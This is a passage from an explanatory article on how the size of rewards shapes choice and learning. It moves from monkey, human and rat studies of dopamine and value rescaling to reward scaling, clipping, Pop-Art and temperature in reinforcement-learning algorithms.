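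Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons, raises the same problem of interpretation. *Computational Modeling of Parkinson's Disease Across Scales* reports that patients move as though they underestimated the opportunity cost of time, even when moving faster would earn them more. It also describes models in which patients are slow because movement feels more effortful to them. Measuring speed alone can't distinguish these explanations, because halving R and doubling Cᵥ have the same effect on the best latency.

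### Faster choices between better options

Deciding also takes time. In the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard theory of choice, the decision-maker collects noisy evidence about two options and adds up the difference until the total reaches a threshold. In the model's usual form, only the difference matters, so choosing between two equally good options should take as long as choosing between two equally poor ones.

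Pirrone, Azab and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence for the speed-value trade-off*, tested this with nine people and four monkeys. The people judged which of two grey patches was brighter, and the monkeys chose between two drinks of different sizes. On some trials, the patches were equally bright on average or the drinks were the same size. The people decided faster when both patches were brighter, and the monkeys decided faster when both drinks were larger. Higher value can also speed up responses when only one option is offered. In *Inverted activity patterns in ventromedial prefrontal cortex during value-guided decision-making*, macaques took 0.92 seconds on average to respond to their favourite option and 1.12 seconds to respond to their least favourite when each appeared alone.

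*Absolutely relative or relatively absolute* (Teodorescu, Moran and Usher, 2015) compared multiplication with addition, using unequal patches of light. The table shows the results of the first experiment, which had seven participants.

| Change | Brightness of the two patches | Time for a correct answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.95 seconds | 86% |
| Both multiplied by 1.5 | 0.6 and 0.45 | 0.83 seconds | 86% |
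| 0.2 added to both | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.87 seconds | 77% |

Multiplying the brightness left accuracy unchanged but made people faster. Someone who recorded only their choices would have concluded that they were indifferent to scale. But these results mainly concern how people process evidence, because brightness isn't reward and the participants gained nothing by finding a brighter pair.

### Does the cost of time explain the speed?

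A decision-maker might choose faster among good options because delay loses more utility when the options are better. Steverson and colleagues compare an *additive* time cost, which subtracts a fixed amount of utility for each second of thought, with a *multiplicative* one, which subtracts a fraction of the utility of the option eventually chosen. They prove that adding a constant to the utility of every option leaves the best decision time unchanged under an additive cost and never lengthens it under a multiplicative one.

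They call this change "value scaling", but it is a shift in the sense used here. Doubling has a different effect. Suppose that another second of thought would raise the expected utility of the choice by 0.2, and that the evidence stays equally informative when the utilities change.

| Change | Typical utility of an option | Gain from another second | With an additive cost of 0.3 | With a multiplicative cost of 1% |
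|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.2 | Choose now | Keep thinking (cost 0.05) |
| 45 added to each option | 50 | 0.2 | Choose now | Choose now (cost 0.5) |
| All options doubled | 10 | 0.4 | Keep thinking | Keep thinking (cost 0.1) |

If the cost of thinking is multiplicative, doubling the value of every option doubles both the gain from thinking and its cost, so the best decision time stays the same. If the cost is additive, the gain doubles but the cost per second doesn't, so further thought becomes more worthwhile. In this example, doubling every value shouldn't speed up the decision under either kind of cost. Experiments with equal options can't separate doubling from adding a constant so easily, because going from two options worth 3 to two worth 6 both doubles each value and adds 3 to it.

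To test their theory, Steverson and colleagues had 80 people choose between gambles that could pay $20, $5 or a snack. In half of the blocks, they moved 20 percentage points of probability from the $5 prize to the $20 prize in every gamble. This adds the same amount to the expected utility of each gamble, whatever utilities a person assigns to the prizes. People took 3.71 seconds on average to choose in these blocks and 3.96 seconds in the others, which fits a multiplicative cost. The theory also predicts that faster decisions will be less consistent, but Steverson and colleagues found no drop in consistency.

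A curved utility function could also explain why people choose faster between two good options, even with an additive cost. In *Magnitude-sensitive reaction times reveal non-linear time costs in multi-alternative decision-making*, Marshall, Reina and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the explanations by using three options. They calculated that curved utility would then have only a weak effect on decision times under an additive cost, whereas multiplicative costs would have a strong effect.

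Marshall and colleagues then tested 117 people with three equally bright patches and 200 slime moulds with three equally rich food sources. The people responded faster when the patches were brighter, and the slime moulds, single-celled organisms without a nervous system, reached the food sooner when it was richer. Marshall and colleagues conclude that multiplicative time costs are the leading explanation. But the people received no reward, so a delay couldn't reduce the value of anything they would get. Marshall and colleagues suggest that people were using a mechanism that evolved for choices in the wild, where a competitor may take the food while an animal hesitates. The slime moulds' times include movement as well as choice, so a stronger chemical signal from the richer food might have drawn them faster for reasons unrelated to time costs.

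*Single-trial dynamics explain magnitude sensitive decision making* (Pirrone, Wen and Li, 2018) separated the size of the options in a single choice from the overall level of reward. The 21 participants chose between groups of dots in ten-minute blocks, so slow answers left less time to earn money. In one part of the experiment, a correct answer earned 0.04 yuan in some blocks and 0.08 in others. People chose faster between equal groups when both contained more dots, but the overall level of reward made no detectable difference. This counts against explaining the faster choices purely by an average reward rate like the one in Niv and colleagues' model, although 21 participants may be too few to detect a small effect of reward level.

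Some explanations don't involve the cost of time at all. Pirrone, Reina and colleagues (2022), in *Magnitude-sensitivity*, review several:

- Evidence about larger values may be noisier, so its running total reaches a threshold sooner by chance.
- The brain may accumulate evidence for each option separately, with the two totals suppressing each other more strongly as they grow. High values then speed up the early part of the decision, before suppression builds up.
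- People may give less weight to the option they aren't looking at. If it counts for only 30% of its value, two options worth 5 leave a net difference of 3.5, while two worth 1 leave only 0.7.

The effect still appears when people keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, so gaze probably doesn't explain all of it. Studies comparing the first two models have produced conflicting results about which fits better, and more than one of these mechanisms could operate at once.

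Researchers also disagree about how higher values affect accuracy. The review by Pirrone and colleagues describes choices between high-value options as faster and more random, but Shevlin and Krajbich's group found that people were better at telling high-value options apart. In *Reply to Pirrone and Tsetsos* (2022), Shevlin, Smith and colleagues defend this finding against the suggestion that valuable options simply made people more motivated. If motivation does rise with the value of the options, an experimenter who raises the rewards also changes how much effort people put into the choice.

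## How brains rescale reward

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond to an unexpected reward with a brief burst of firing. In the standard account, the burst reflects a *prediction error*, which is the reward received plus the value now expected, minus the value expected before:

δ = r + γ · V(now) − V(before)

V is the expected return and γ is the discount for one step of delay. Suppose a light tells a thirsty monkey that three drops of juice are coming, and ignore the discount. When the light appears, the expected value rises from 0 to 3, so the error is 0 + 3 − 0 = 3. If three drops then arrive, the error is 3 + 0 − 3 = 0 and the neurons keep firing at their usual rate. If five drops arrive, the error is +2 and the neurons fire in a burst. If only one arrives, the error is −2 and they pause. Many models of learning adjust the expected value by a fraction of the error. If that fraction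 is one tenth, five drops would raise the expected value from 3 to 3.2.

If an experimenter doubles all the reward amounts, every prediction error doubles. Neurons that fired in proportion to the error measured in drops would respond twice as strongly.

Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz (2005), in *Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons*, found that dopamine neurons adapt how they code the value of a reward. They trained two macaques to associate pictures with amounts of liquid. For one monkey, each of three pictures meant an even chance of getting a specific amount or nothing.

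| Possible amounts | Expected amount | Error when liquid arrives | Error as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.05 ml | 0.025 ml | +0.025 ml | 50% |
| 0 or 0.15 ml | 0.075 ml | +0.075 ml | 50% |
| 0 or 0.5 ml | 0.25 ml | +0.25 ml | 50% |

The bursts were nearly identical in all three cases, although the error in millilitres was ten times as large in the last row as in the first. The neurons could respond differently to different volumes, since 43 of 55 fired more for 0.5 ml than for 0.05 ml when the liquid arrived without a picture to predict it.

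Tobler and colleagues suggest that the brain subtracts the expected value from the reward and divides the difference by the variance. Dividing by the variance would overcorrect. If every reward were ten times larger, the variance would be a hundred times larger, so the dopamine bursts would shrink to a tenth of their size. Dividing by the range or the standard deviation, which the paper also mentions, would keep the bursts the same size.

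The neurons did respond more strongly to pictures that promised more liquid, so they signalled the size of the reward when the picture appeared. Only their response to the liquid itself was rescaled. The experiment does not show what would happen to the responses to the pictures if all the amounts doubled.

### Making use of a limited firing range

A neuron's firing rate can't fall below zero or rise above a maximum. It also varies from one trial to the next, so small differences in rate carry little information. Suppose that only 20 levels of firing are distinguishable. If they cover rewards from 0 to 10 ml, each level spans 0.5 ml, and 0.05 ml and 0.15 ml fall into the same one. If they cover only 0 to 0.5 ml, the two amounts are four levels apart. Rescaling lets the neuron use its whole range for the rewards that are likely at the time, much as engineers normalise rewards for artificial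 learners.

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa reported similar rescaling in 2009 in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eye sockets that is important for choosing between goods. Monkeys chose between two juices offered in varying amounts. Some neurons encoded the value of one particular juice, and others encoded the value of whichever juice the monkey chose. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) summarises the results as showing that the same range of firing rates represented different ranges of value in different sessions. If the largest offer rose from 5 drops to 10, each extra drop would change the firing by half as much as before.

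This adjustment takes time and may be incomplete. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai cite a study in which full adaptation seemed to take at least 10 to 20 trials. *Partial adaptation to the value range in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex* (Conen and Padoa-Schioppa, 2019) describes the adaptation as partial, based on later recordings. Human brains seem to rescale too. In *BOLD Subjective Value Signals Exhibit Robust Range Adaptation*, people in a brain scanner chose between a fixed immediate payment and various delayed ones. The values of the delayed payments covered a narrow range in one condition and a wide range in the other. Activity in several regions that track value showed signs of adapting to the range.

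### Rescaled neurons, unchanged preferences

Rescaling each juice separately could distort an animal's choices. Suppose a monkey is offered up to 2 drops of juice A or up to 5 drops of juice B. One drop of A then makes the neurons for A fire at half their maximum rate, and 2.5 drops of B do the same to the neurons for B. If the brain simply compared firing rates, the monkey would treat these offers as equal. Raising the limit for B to 10 drops would make one drop of A equal to 5 drops of B, even though neither juice tastes any different.

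Rustichini, Conen and colleagues looked for this distortion in two monkeys over 220 sessions (*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, 2017). Halfway through each session, they halved or doubled the range of one of the juices. If the monkeys had chosen by comparing raw firing rates, the relative value of the juices would have changed by a factor of two. The ratio of relative values between the two halves averaged 1.006, so the monkeys' preferences hardly changed. Some later stage of the decision must therefore correct for the rescaling, perhaps by giving more weight to neurons whose range has widened.

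Rescaling values can improve choices even though the brain later undoes the effect. The more steeply a neuron's firing changes with value, the less its random variation matters when two offers are close. Rustichini and colleagues prove that, for neurons whose firing changes linearly with value, adapting fully to the range of values maximises the expected payoff, even with the later correction.

This suggests how an animal could choose with some randomness and still ignore reward scale. In the earlier softmax example, doubling both values raised the share of better choices from 73% to 88%. If doubling the values also halves the response to each unit of value, the difference in firing stays the same and the animal still picks the better option 73% of the time, as if the temperature had doubled along with the rewards. If the response per unit falls only to 70% of its old level, that share rises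 to 80%. Such rescaling could explain why McLean and Blampied's pigeons were no more sensitive to reward frequency when the rewards were large, though nobody recorded from those birds' neurons.

Noise may also affect the shape of the utility function. *Optimal utility and probability functions for agents with finite computational precision*, by Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues, simulates a decision-maker with noisy comparisons. It earned more if its internal values levelled off at large amounts than if they were accurate. Levelling off reverses the order of a few pairs of gambles, but it moves many other pairs further apart, so noise is less likely to reverse them. The simulations confine internal values to a fixed range. Without this limit, a decision-maker could make the noise negligible by multiplying all its values by a thousand.

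### A utility curve in dopamine responses

Tobler and colleagues measured rewards in millilitres, but a reward's utility to the monkey may not be proportional to its volume. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* (Stauffer, Lak and Schultz, 2014) measured utility separately, using a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's method.

In one experiment, two rhesus monkeys chose between a certain amount of juice and an even gamble between 0.1 ml and 1.2 ml. The utility of 0.1 ml was set at 0 and that of 1.2 ml at 1. On one day, a monkey was indifferent between the gamble and 0.76 ml for certain, so 0.76 ml had a utility of 0.5. Gambles between 0.1 and 0.76 ml and between 0.76 and 1.2 ml then gave 0.57 ml a utility of 0.25 and 0.85 ml a utility of 0.75. Further gambles filled in the rest of the curve. For both monkeys it was S-shaped, so an extra drop added most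 utility in the middle of the range. The curves also predicted the monkeys' choices in 12 new gambles.

The researchers then recorded from 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys received the results of three gambles: 0.1 or 0.4 ml, 0.5 or 0.8 ml, and 0.9 or 1.2 ml. The larger amount always exceeded the gamble's average by 0.15 ml, but it produced a much larger burst in the middle gamble, where the utility curve was steepest. Relative to the neurons' usual firing, the effect size was 1.4 for the middle gamble and 0.7 and 0.6 for the others. Neurons encoding errors in millilitres would have produced equal bursts in all three. Responses to the smaller amounts showed no significant relation to utility across the neurons as a whole, perhaps because a neuron that already fires slowly has little room to slow down.

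In a further test, 37 other neurons responded to unpredicted juice, and their responses rose with the amount of juice in much the same way as each monkey's utility curve. Stauffer and colleagues rescaled both to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, so the match is only in shape and doesn't reveal an absolute size of utility. Doubling every number on the utility curve wouldn't change the evidence, as we would expect from the theorem about utility functions.

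These results conflict with one part of Tobler and colleagues' findings. The three gambles had equal ranges in millilitres but unequal ranges in utility. Neurons that adapted fully to each gamble's range, whether in millilitres or in utility, would have given three equal bursts. Stauffer and colleagues acknowledge that the neurons they recorded didn't adapt to the individual gambles, and suggest that the wider range and more demanding variation of the rewards may have prevented it. The monkeys' preferences didn't seem to adapt to the range either. When the researchers measured utility only between 0 and 0.5 ml, they found the first part of the original S-shaped curve, not a smaller copy of the whole curve.

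A rescaled signal can still reflect utility if the same factor applies to everything the animal compares. Dividing all the responses in a session by two, for example, changes only their unit. If each picture has its own factor, however, a burst for 0.05 ml can equal a burst for 0.5 ml. An animal that learned only from such bursts could tell which result was better after each picture, but it would have no basis for choosing between the pictures.

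### Good choices within a context, bad ones between contexts

People make mistakes of this kind. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (2018), Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues had 60 people learn about pairs of unfamiliar symbols by trial and error. In one pair, each symbol paid either €1 or nothing. The better one paid out 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. A second pair had the same probabilities but paid 10 cents. Two more pairs involved losses, of €1 in one and 10 cents in the other, and the better symbol lost money less often.

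People chose the better symbol more often when the stakes were €1, but the difference was small for a tenfold change in reward. It was about 10 percentage points in a first experiment and about 5 in a second, where half of the trials also showed what the other symbol would have paid.

In a final test, people saw the symbols in new combinations and picked the one they thought was worth more. They chose the better 10-cent symbol in 71% of the trials in which it appeared and the worse €1 symbol in 41%, even though the 10-cent symbol was worth 7.5 cents on average and the €1 symbol 25 cents.

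Bavard and colleagues explain this with a model in which people learn from a mixture of the actual reward and a rescaled one:

mixed reward = ω · rescaled reward + (1 − ω) · actual reward

The rescaled reward is 1 for the better outcome in a pair and 0 for the worse, whatever the stakes. ω ranges from 0, where people would learn from the actual amounts, to 1, where they would ignore the stakes. The best-fitting value was 0.5 on average. The table shows what each symbol is worth at ω = 0.5, with amounts in euros.

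| Symbol | Actual average reward | Fully rescaled (ω = 1) | Half rescaled (ω = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1, pays 75% of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| €1, pays 25% of the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 cents, pays 75% of the time | 0.075 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| 10 cents, pays 25% of the time | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

With half rescaling (ω = 0.5), the gap between the two 10-cent symbols grows from 0.05 to about 0.27, which makes the better one much easier to pick out. But that symbol also looks better than the worse €1 symbol. Any ω above about 0.26 produces this mistake. People with a higher ω did better with the 10-cent pairs during learning and worse in the final test.

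The preference for the better 10-cent symbol doesn't by itself prove that people rescaled rewards, because someone for whom 10 cents has more than a third of the utility of €1 would have the same preference without rescaling. The choices involving losses are stronger evidence. People chose a symbol that lost 10 cents a quarter of the time more often than one that won 10 cents a quarter of the time (56% against 42%). No utility function that rises with money can produce that preference, but it makes sense if people remember the losing symbol as the better one in its pair. No money was at stake in the final test, though, so people may have chosen less carefully than they would have for real payments.

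Rescaling seems to depend on learning what the context is. Actual amounts predicted choices better in the first half of a session, while rescaled amounts predicted them better in the second. The average ω was higher in the experiment where people saw the outcome of the option they had not chosen (0.58 versus 0.34), and people who realised that the symbols came in fixed pairs also tended to have a higher ω.

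These experiments used only two outcomes per pair, so they reveal little about the exact form of the rescaling. Two rules are common in the literature. *Range normalisation* subtracts the lowest value in a context and divides by the range, while *divisive normalisation* divides each value by the total or average of the values on offer. Rewards of 10, 20 and 30 become 0, 0.5 and 1 under the first rule and 0.17, 0.33 and 0.5 under the second, if we divide by the total. Doubling all the rewards does not change these values under either rule. Adding 10 to each reward does not change them under the first rule, but gives 0.22, 0.33 and 0.44 under the second. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* compared the rules by varying both the range of values and the number of options, and its results favoured range normalisation.

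### When rewards shrink

Past rewards can also affect how hard an animal works for the present one. In 1942 the psychologist Leo Crespi reported an experiment in which rats ran down an alley for food. Some got 256 small pellets per run, while others got 16. When Crespi cut the first group to 16 pellets, they soon ran more slowly than the rats that had always got 16. Psychologists call this *negative contrast*.

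The comparison group is needed because even a perfect utility maximiser should slow down when the food is cut and the effort of running stays the same. After the switch, both groups ran the same distance for the same 16 pellets, so the difference between them must have come from their histories.

Negative contrast is fairly dependable in rats. Charles Flaherty and others repeatedly found that rats moved from a 32% sugar solution to a 4% solution lick less than rats that have only ever had the weaker one, though they usually recover within days. But in 1967, Lowes and Bitterman found that goldfish switched from a large reward to a small one kept responding much as before. Crespi also found the opposite effect, in which rats moved up from 1 pellet to 16 ran faster than those used to 16, but later researchers found this harder to reproduce. One reason may be that rats already running close to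 top speed have little room to improve.

A simple prediction-error model explains why the rats slowed down, but not why they ran slower than the comparison group. In the model, their expected reward falls from 256 pellets towards 16 but never below it, so they should end up running as fast as the comparison group. Range adaptation could explain the extra drop. To a brain still adapted to a range of 0 to 256, 16 pellets are only 6% of the maximum, whereas for the comparison group they are 100%. The effect would fade as the brain adapted to the new range. Alternatively, the unexpected loss may have caused frustration or a search for the missing food. Even an ideal planner might slow down if it took the cut as a sign that the food was running out.

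### Memory that blurs in proportion

An animal could also become insensitive to reward scale because of how it remembers amounts. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber found that the smallest difference people can notice grows with the size of what they are comparing. Someone who can just distinguish 10 kg from 11 kg, for example, can just distinguish 20 kg from about 22 kg.

*Scalar utility theory* applies this to remembered rewards. *Scalar utility theory and proportional processing* (Rosenström, Wiesner and Houston, 2016) describes an animal's memory of an amount m as a bell curve centred on m, with standard deviation w · m. The constant w depends on the species and the kind of reward, but not on the amount. To choose between two options, the animal draws one value at random from its memory of each and takes the option with the larger value.

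For fixed amounts a and b, the difference between the two draws has a mean of a − b and a standard deviation of w · √(a² + b²). The probability of choosing a is therefore

P(a) = Φ( (a − b) / (w · √(a² + b²)) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Multiplying both amounts by the same number multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the probability doesn't change. If the noise had the same size for every amount, doubling the rewards would make choices more consistent, as it does under softmax. The table compares the two kinds of noise, with w = 0.5 in one case and a fixed standard deviation of 1 in the other.

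| Amounts | Larger amount chosen, proportional noise | Larger amount chosen, fixed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 81% | 76% |
| Both doubled | 81% | 92% |
| Ten added to both | 55% | 76% |

The theory assumes, based on Weber's law, that memory noise grows with the amount, and its predictions about choice follow from that assumption. It doesn't explain why the noise grows.

It also predicts how animals respond to risk. Suppose an animal can have 4 drops for certain or an even gamble between 2 drops and 8. With w = 0.5, a draw from its memory of 4 drops beats a draw from its memory of 2 drops 81% of the time and a draw from its memory of 8 drops 19% of the time. Overall, it chooses the certain reward half the time, although the gamble gives 5 drops on average. An observer might conclude that the animal's utility levels off at larger amounts, but in this theory it is only trying to get the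 most juice and has a poor memory for large rewards. (With other probabilities, the theory can predict a preference for the gamble instead.)

The theory also predicts that multiplying all the amounts by the same number won't affect these choices. Holt and Laury's participants don't fit this prediction, because they became more cautious when the prizes were at least 20 times as large. But they could read the prizes off a page, so memory may have played little part in their decisions. Rosenström and colleagues also note that the theory can't explain why an animal's attitude to risk changes with its internal state and surroundings.

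Rosenström and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require knowing w. An experimenter measures how often an animal chooses 4 drops over 2 and how often it chooses 4 over 8. If the animal chooses by sampling from memory, the rate at which it chooses 4 drops over an even gamble between 2 and 8 should be the average of those two rates. This prediction holds even if the memories don't follow a bell curve, so a clear failure would count against the idea that animals choose by sampling from memory. In 2016, Rosenström and colleagues knew of no one who had tried the test.

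## How reward scale enters a learning algorithm

AIXI recalculates its best policy at every step, whereas a practical program starts with an almost arbitrary policy and improves it through many small changes. The rewards affect the size of these changes, so doubling the rewards can make the program find the best policy sooner, later or not at all.

### From a reward to a change in behaviour

Suppose a program repeatedly chooses between two actions, A and B. It stores an adjustable number for each, called a preference, and turns the preferences into probabilities by softmax with a temperature of 1. A neural network does the same job with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, written θ. If π(a) is the probability of action a and r(a) is its reward, the expected reward is

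J(θ) = Σ π(a) · r(a)

To improve, the program needs the gradient ∇J, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises J fastest. The rewards don't depend on the parameters, so

∇J = Σ r(a) · ∇π(a)

The program can't calculate this sum without knowing the reward for every action. But ∇π(a) equals π(a) · ∇ln π(a), and substituting this turns the sum into an average over the actions that the program actually takes:

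∇J = Σ π(a) · r(a) · ∇ln π(a) = E[r · ∇ln π]

The program can therefore try one action, treat the result as a rough estimate of the average, and take a small step in that direction:

θ ← θ + α · r · ∇ln π(a)

This is the *policy-gradient* update, and α is the *learning rate*. In a task with many steps, the return that follows the action replaces r. The reward appears only in the product α · r, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling the learning rate.

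If A and B start out equally likely, then after the agent chooses A, ∇ln π is +0.5 for A's preference and −0.5 for B's. With a learning rate α of 0.1, a reward of 1 moves the preferences from 0 to 0.05 and −0.05, which raises A's probability to 52.5%. A reward of 2 moves them twice as far, to 0.1 and −0.1.

| Reward for A | Probability of A after one try |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0025% |
| 1 | 52.5% |
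| 2 | 55% |
| 10 | 73% |
| 100 | 99.995% |

Suppose option A gives a reward of 100 and option B gives 200. If the program tries A first, it will then choose B only about once in 22,000 choices, so it may never learn that B is better. With rewards of 1 and 2, it would still choose B 47.5% of the time. When rewards are very small, learning is slow, since it takes about a thousand rewards of 0.001 to change the program as much as a single reward of 1.

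An engineer who knows that the rewards have doubled can halve the learning rate and get exactly the same training run. But the size of the returns is often unknown in advance, and it changes as the program improves.

### Adding a constant makes learning noisier

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the average update in a single choice like this one. It adds the constant times the average of ∇ln π to the average update. The average of ∇ln π is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so any increase in one comes with an equal total decrease in the others.

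Individual updates do change. The table shows how much one try changes the preference for A relative to B, starting from equal odds with α = 0.1.

| Rewards for A and B | Change after trying A | Change after trying B | Average change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | +0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 11 and 10 | +1.1 | −1.0 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 11 and 10, minus a baseline of 10.5 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

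With rewards of 11 and 10, the program becomes much more likely to repeat whichever action it has just tried. If it tries B first, it will choose B 73% of the time on the next round, although A is better. The average change still favours A, but the random variation is so large that the program needs many more tries to learn this reliably. When the constant added to both rewards is large, the variance of the changes grows roughly with the square of that constant.

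Subtracting a number called a *baseline* from each reward before the update can greatly reduce this noise. The baseline must not depend on the action chosen. The average update then stays the same, for the reason just given. Many programs train a second network, the *critic*, to predict the return, and use its prediction as the baseline. The return minus this prediction is the *advantage*, which is positive if the return was higher than predicted.

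Subtracting a baseline doesn't remove the effect of scale. If rewards of 11 and 10 are doubled to 22 and 20, the baseline goes from 10.5 to 21 and the change after either action doubles from 0.05 to 0.1. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), very large advantages can make updates too aggressive, and tiny advantages can make updates vanish.

### What restores invariance and what breaks it

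Most engineers use an *optimiser*, a rule that converts gradients into changes to the parameters. The popular Adam optimiser keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and of its square, then divides the average gradient by the square root of the average square. If all the gradients double, the top and bottom of this fraction both double, so the parameters change by the same amount as before.

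In practice, Adam adds a small constant to the denominator of its update to avoid dividing by zero. If the constant is 0.001, a steady gradient of 0.1 produces 99% of a full step, and doubling it makes almost no difference. A steady gradient of 0.0001 produces only 9% of a full step, and doubling it raises this to 17%. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, found this pattern in data from 12 Atari games. Adam's updates were about the same size whenever the program's errors were large, but smaller when the errors were small.

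Adam rescales only the total gradient for each parameter. If two parts of the objective contribute to that total and one contribution grows, Adam can't restore the balance between them. This can happen when a policy and a critic train the same network. The critic usually learns by minimising its squared prediction error, so doubling all returns and predictions quadruples its part of the objective but only doubles the policy's. The critic then has more influence on the network's updates.

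*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that doubling the values a network must predict quadruples the updates to its lower layers. This is because the error doubles, and so do the top-layer weights that multiply the error as it passes down.

*Gradient clipping*, which shortens any gradient above a fixed length, can make this imbalance worse. Suppose the policy's part of the gradient has a length of 0.6, the critic's part has a length of 0.8, and they affect different parameters. Together they have a length of 1, which is also the limit. If doubling the rewards doubles the policy's part and quadruples the critic's, the lengths become 1.2 and 3.2. Clipping then reduces them to 0.35 and 0.94. The rewards have doubled, but the policy moves little more than half as far as before. (Adam can undo a steady reduction of this kind, but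 not one that varies from update to update.)

Doubling the rewards also halves the relative influence of an entropy bonus, as it did for the maximum-entropy agent. It similarly reduces the relative influence of *weight decay*, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025), which uses the policy-gradient update to train robot controllers, multiplying the returns by 0.05 was important for stable training in simulation. According to the paper, this isn't equivalent to lowering the learning rate, because scaling down the returns doesn't scale down the weight decay.

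Random ε-greedy exploration does not depend on reward size, but noise of a fixed size in the value estimates matters less as the values grow.

Even a planner can be sensitive to reward scale if it relies on sampling. UCT, a method that many game-playing programs use, simulates possible moves and adds a bonus to each move's average return, with larger bonuses for moves it has rarely tried. Suppose a familiar move has an average return of 3 and a bonus of 0.2, while an unfamiliar one has an average return of 2 and a bonus of 1.5. UCT tries the unfamiliar move next, because 3.5 is more than 3.2. If the returns double but the bonuses don't, the totals become 6.2 for the familiar move and 5.5 for the unfamiliar one, so UCT chooses the familiar move. *Investigating Scale Independent UCT Exploration Factor Strategies* (2025) states the general rule that multiplying the rewards by a number is equivalent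 to dividing the exploration constant, which scales the bonus, by that number.

Initial value estimates can matter just as much. Suppose a program always takes the action with the highest estimated value, both estimates start at 5, and the actions bring rewards of 1 and 2. Trying either action lowers its estimate, so the program tries both and settles on the better one. If the rewards are 10 and 20 instead, and the program tries the worse action first, the estimate for that action rises towards 10 while the other stays at 5, so the program never tries the better action.

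### Clipped rewards and ignored ghosts

In 2015, researchers at DeepMind published DQN, a program that learned to play dozens of Atari games using the same settings for every game. Reward sizes vary widely between these games. In Pong, the rewards are −1, 0 and 1, while a single event in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600 points. DQN therefore used *reward clipping*, which turns every reward above 1 into 1 and every reward below −1 into −1.

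If all of a program's rewards are at least 1, doubling them has no effect after clipping, because rewards of 200 and 400 both become 1. But clipping also changes the ratios between rewards, which can change the best policy. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost between 200 and 1,600 (van Hasselt and Hessel, 2018, *Preserving Outputs Precisely while Adaptively Rescaling Targets*). Ten pellets are therefore worth half as much as the lowest-scoring ghost before clipping, but ten times as much after it. The program trained with clipped rewards ate pellets and never chased ghosts.

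Clipping does no harm in Pong, where the rewards already lie between −1 and 1. It works better in many other games than this example suggests, because an agent that collects rewards frequently usually gets a high score.

### Pop-Art

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed an alternative called Pop-Art, which rescales the values that the network learns to predict. It keeps running estimates of their mean and standard deviation, subtracts the mean from each value and divides the result by the standard deviation. The program then converts the network's predictions back into points.

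A new estimate of the mean or standard deviation would normally change every prediction, including accurate ones. Suppose the mean is 20, the standard deviation is 10 and the network's output is 1.5, which stands for 35 points. If the estimates change to 25 and 20, the same output would stand for 55 points. Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the network's last layer so that the output becomes 0.5, which again stands for 35.

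Van Hasselt and colleagues tested three versions of an improved DQN on 57 Atari games. Without reward clipping, the typical size of the gradient varied by more than six orders of magnitude across 95% of the games, so no single learning rate could suit them all. Clipping reduced this range to almost four orders of magnitude, and replacing clipping with Pop-Art reduced it to less than two.

Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%, the median difference in favour of Pop-Art was 0.4%, but the mean was 34% because the gains in some games were very large. In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art program hunted ghosts and scored more than the program trained with clipping.

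In other games, the true rewards led to worse play. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art program learned to destroy a mothership quickly, which brings many points and advances the game to the next level. The clipped program shot at everything that moved and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that discounting was partly responsible, because both programs gave little weight to rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away. Pop-Art let the program pursue its actual objective, which was therefore not the same as maximising the final score.

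### Tuning the scale by hand

Researchers training simulated robots often multiplied the rewards by a number such as 0.1 to get better results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) tested this practice on two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. Both were trained with DDPG, an algorithm that trains one network to estimate the value of movements and another to choose them.

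Rescaling rewards often had a large but inconsistent effect. Multipliers of 1 or 10 often worked well, while very small ones seriously harmed learning. On HalfCheetah, the program failed to learn with some multipliers below 0.01. The effect also changed when Henderson and colleagues added layer normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network.

The experiments used a fixed penalty on large weights in the value network and exploration noise of a fixed size. The penalty would have had more influence when the rewards were small, which may explain part of the failure, though the experiments didn't isolate its effect.

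Chance could explain some of the inconsistency. Henderson and colleagues trained each version five times from different random starting points. They also ran another algorithm ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups differed significantly. Moderate differences between reward scales are therefore hard to interpret, but a complete failure to learn is less likely to be due to chance.

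It is clearer why reward scale affects soft actor-critic, a maximum-entropy algorithm, because larger rewards act like a lower temperature, which makes actions less random. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) varied the scale for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The program moved almost at random when rewards were small, and performed much worse. With large rewards, it learned quickly at first but soon stopped exploring and ended up with a poor way of moving. Reward scale was the only setting that needed tuning, and the best value differed from task to task.

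A later version adjusts the temperature automatically. The engineer chooses a target entropy, and the program changes its temperature, α, by minimising

J(α) = E[−α · (ln π(a) + target entropy)]

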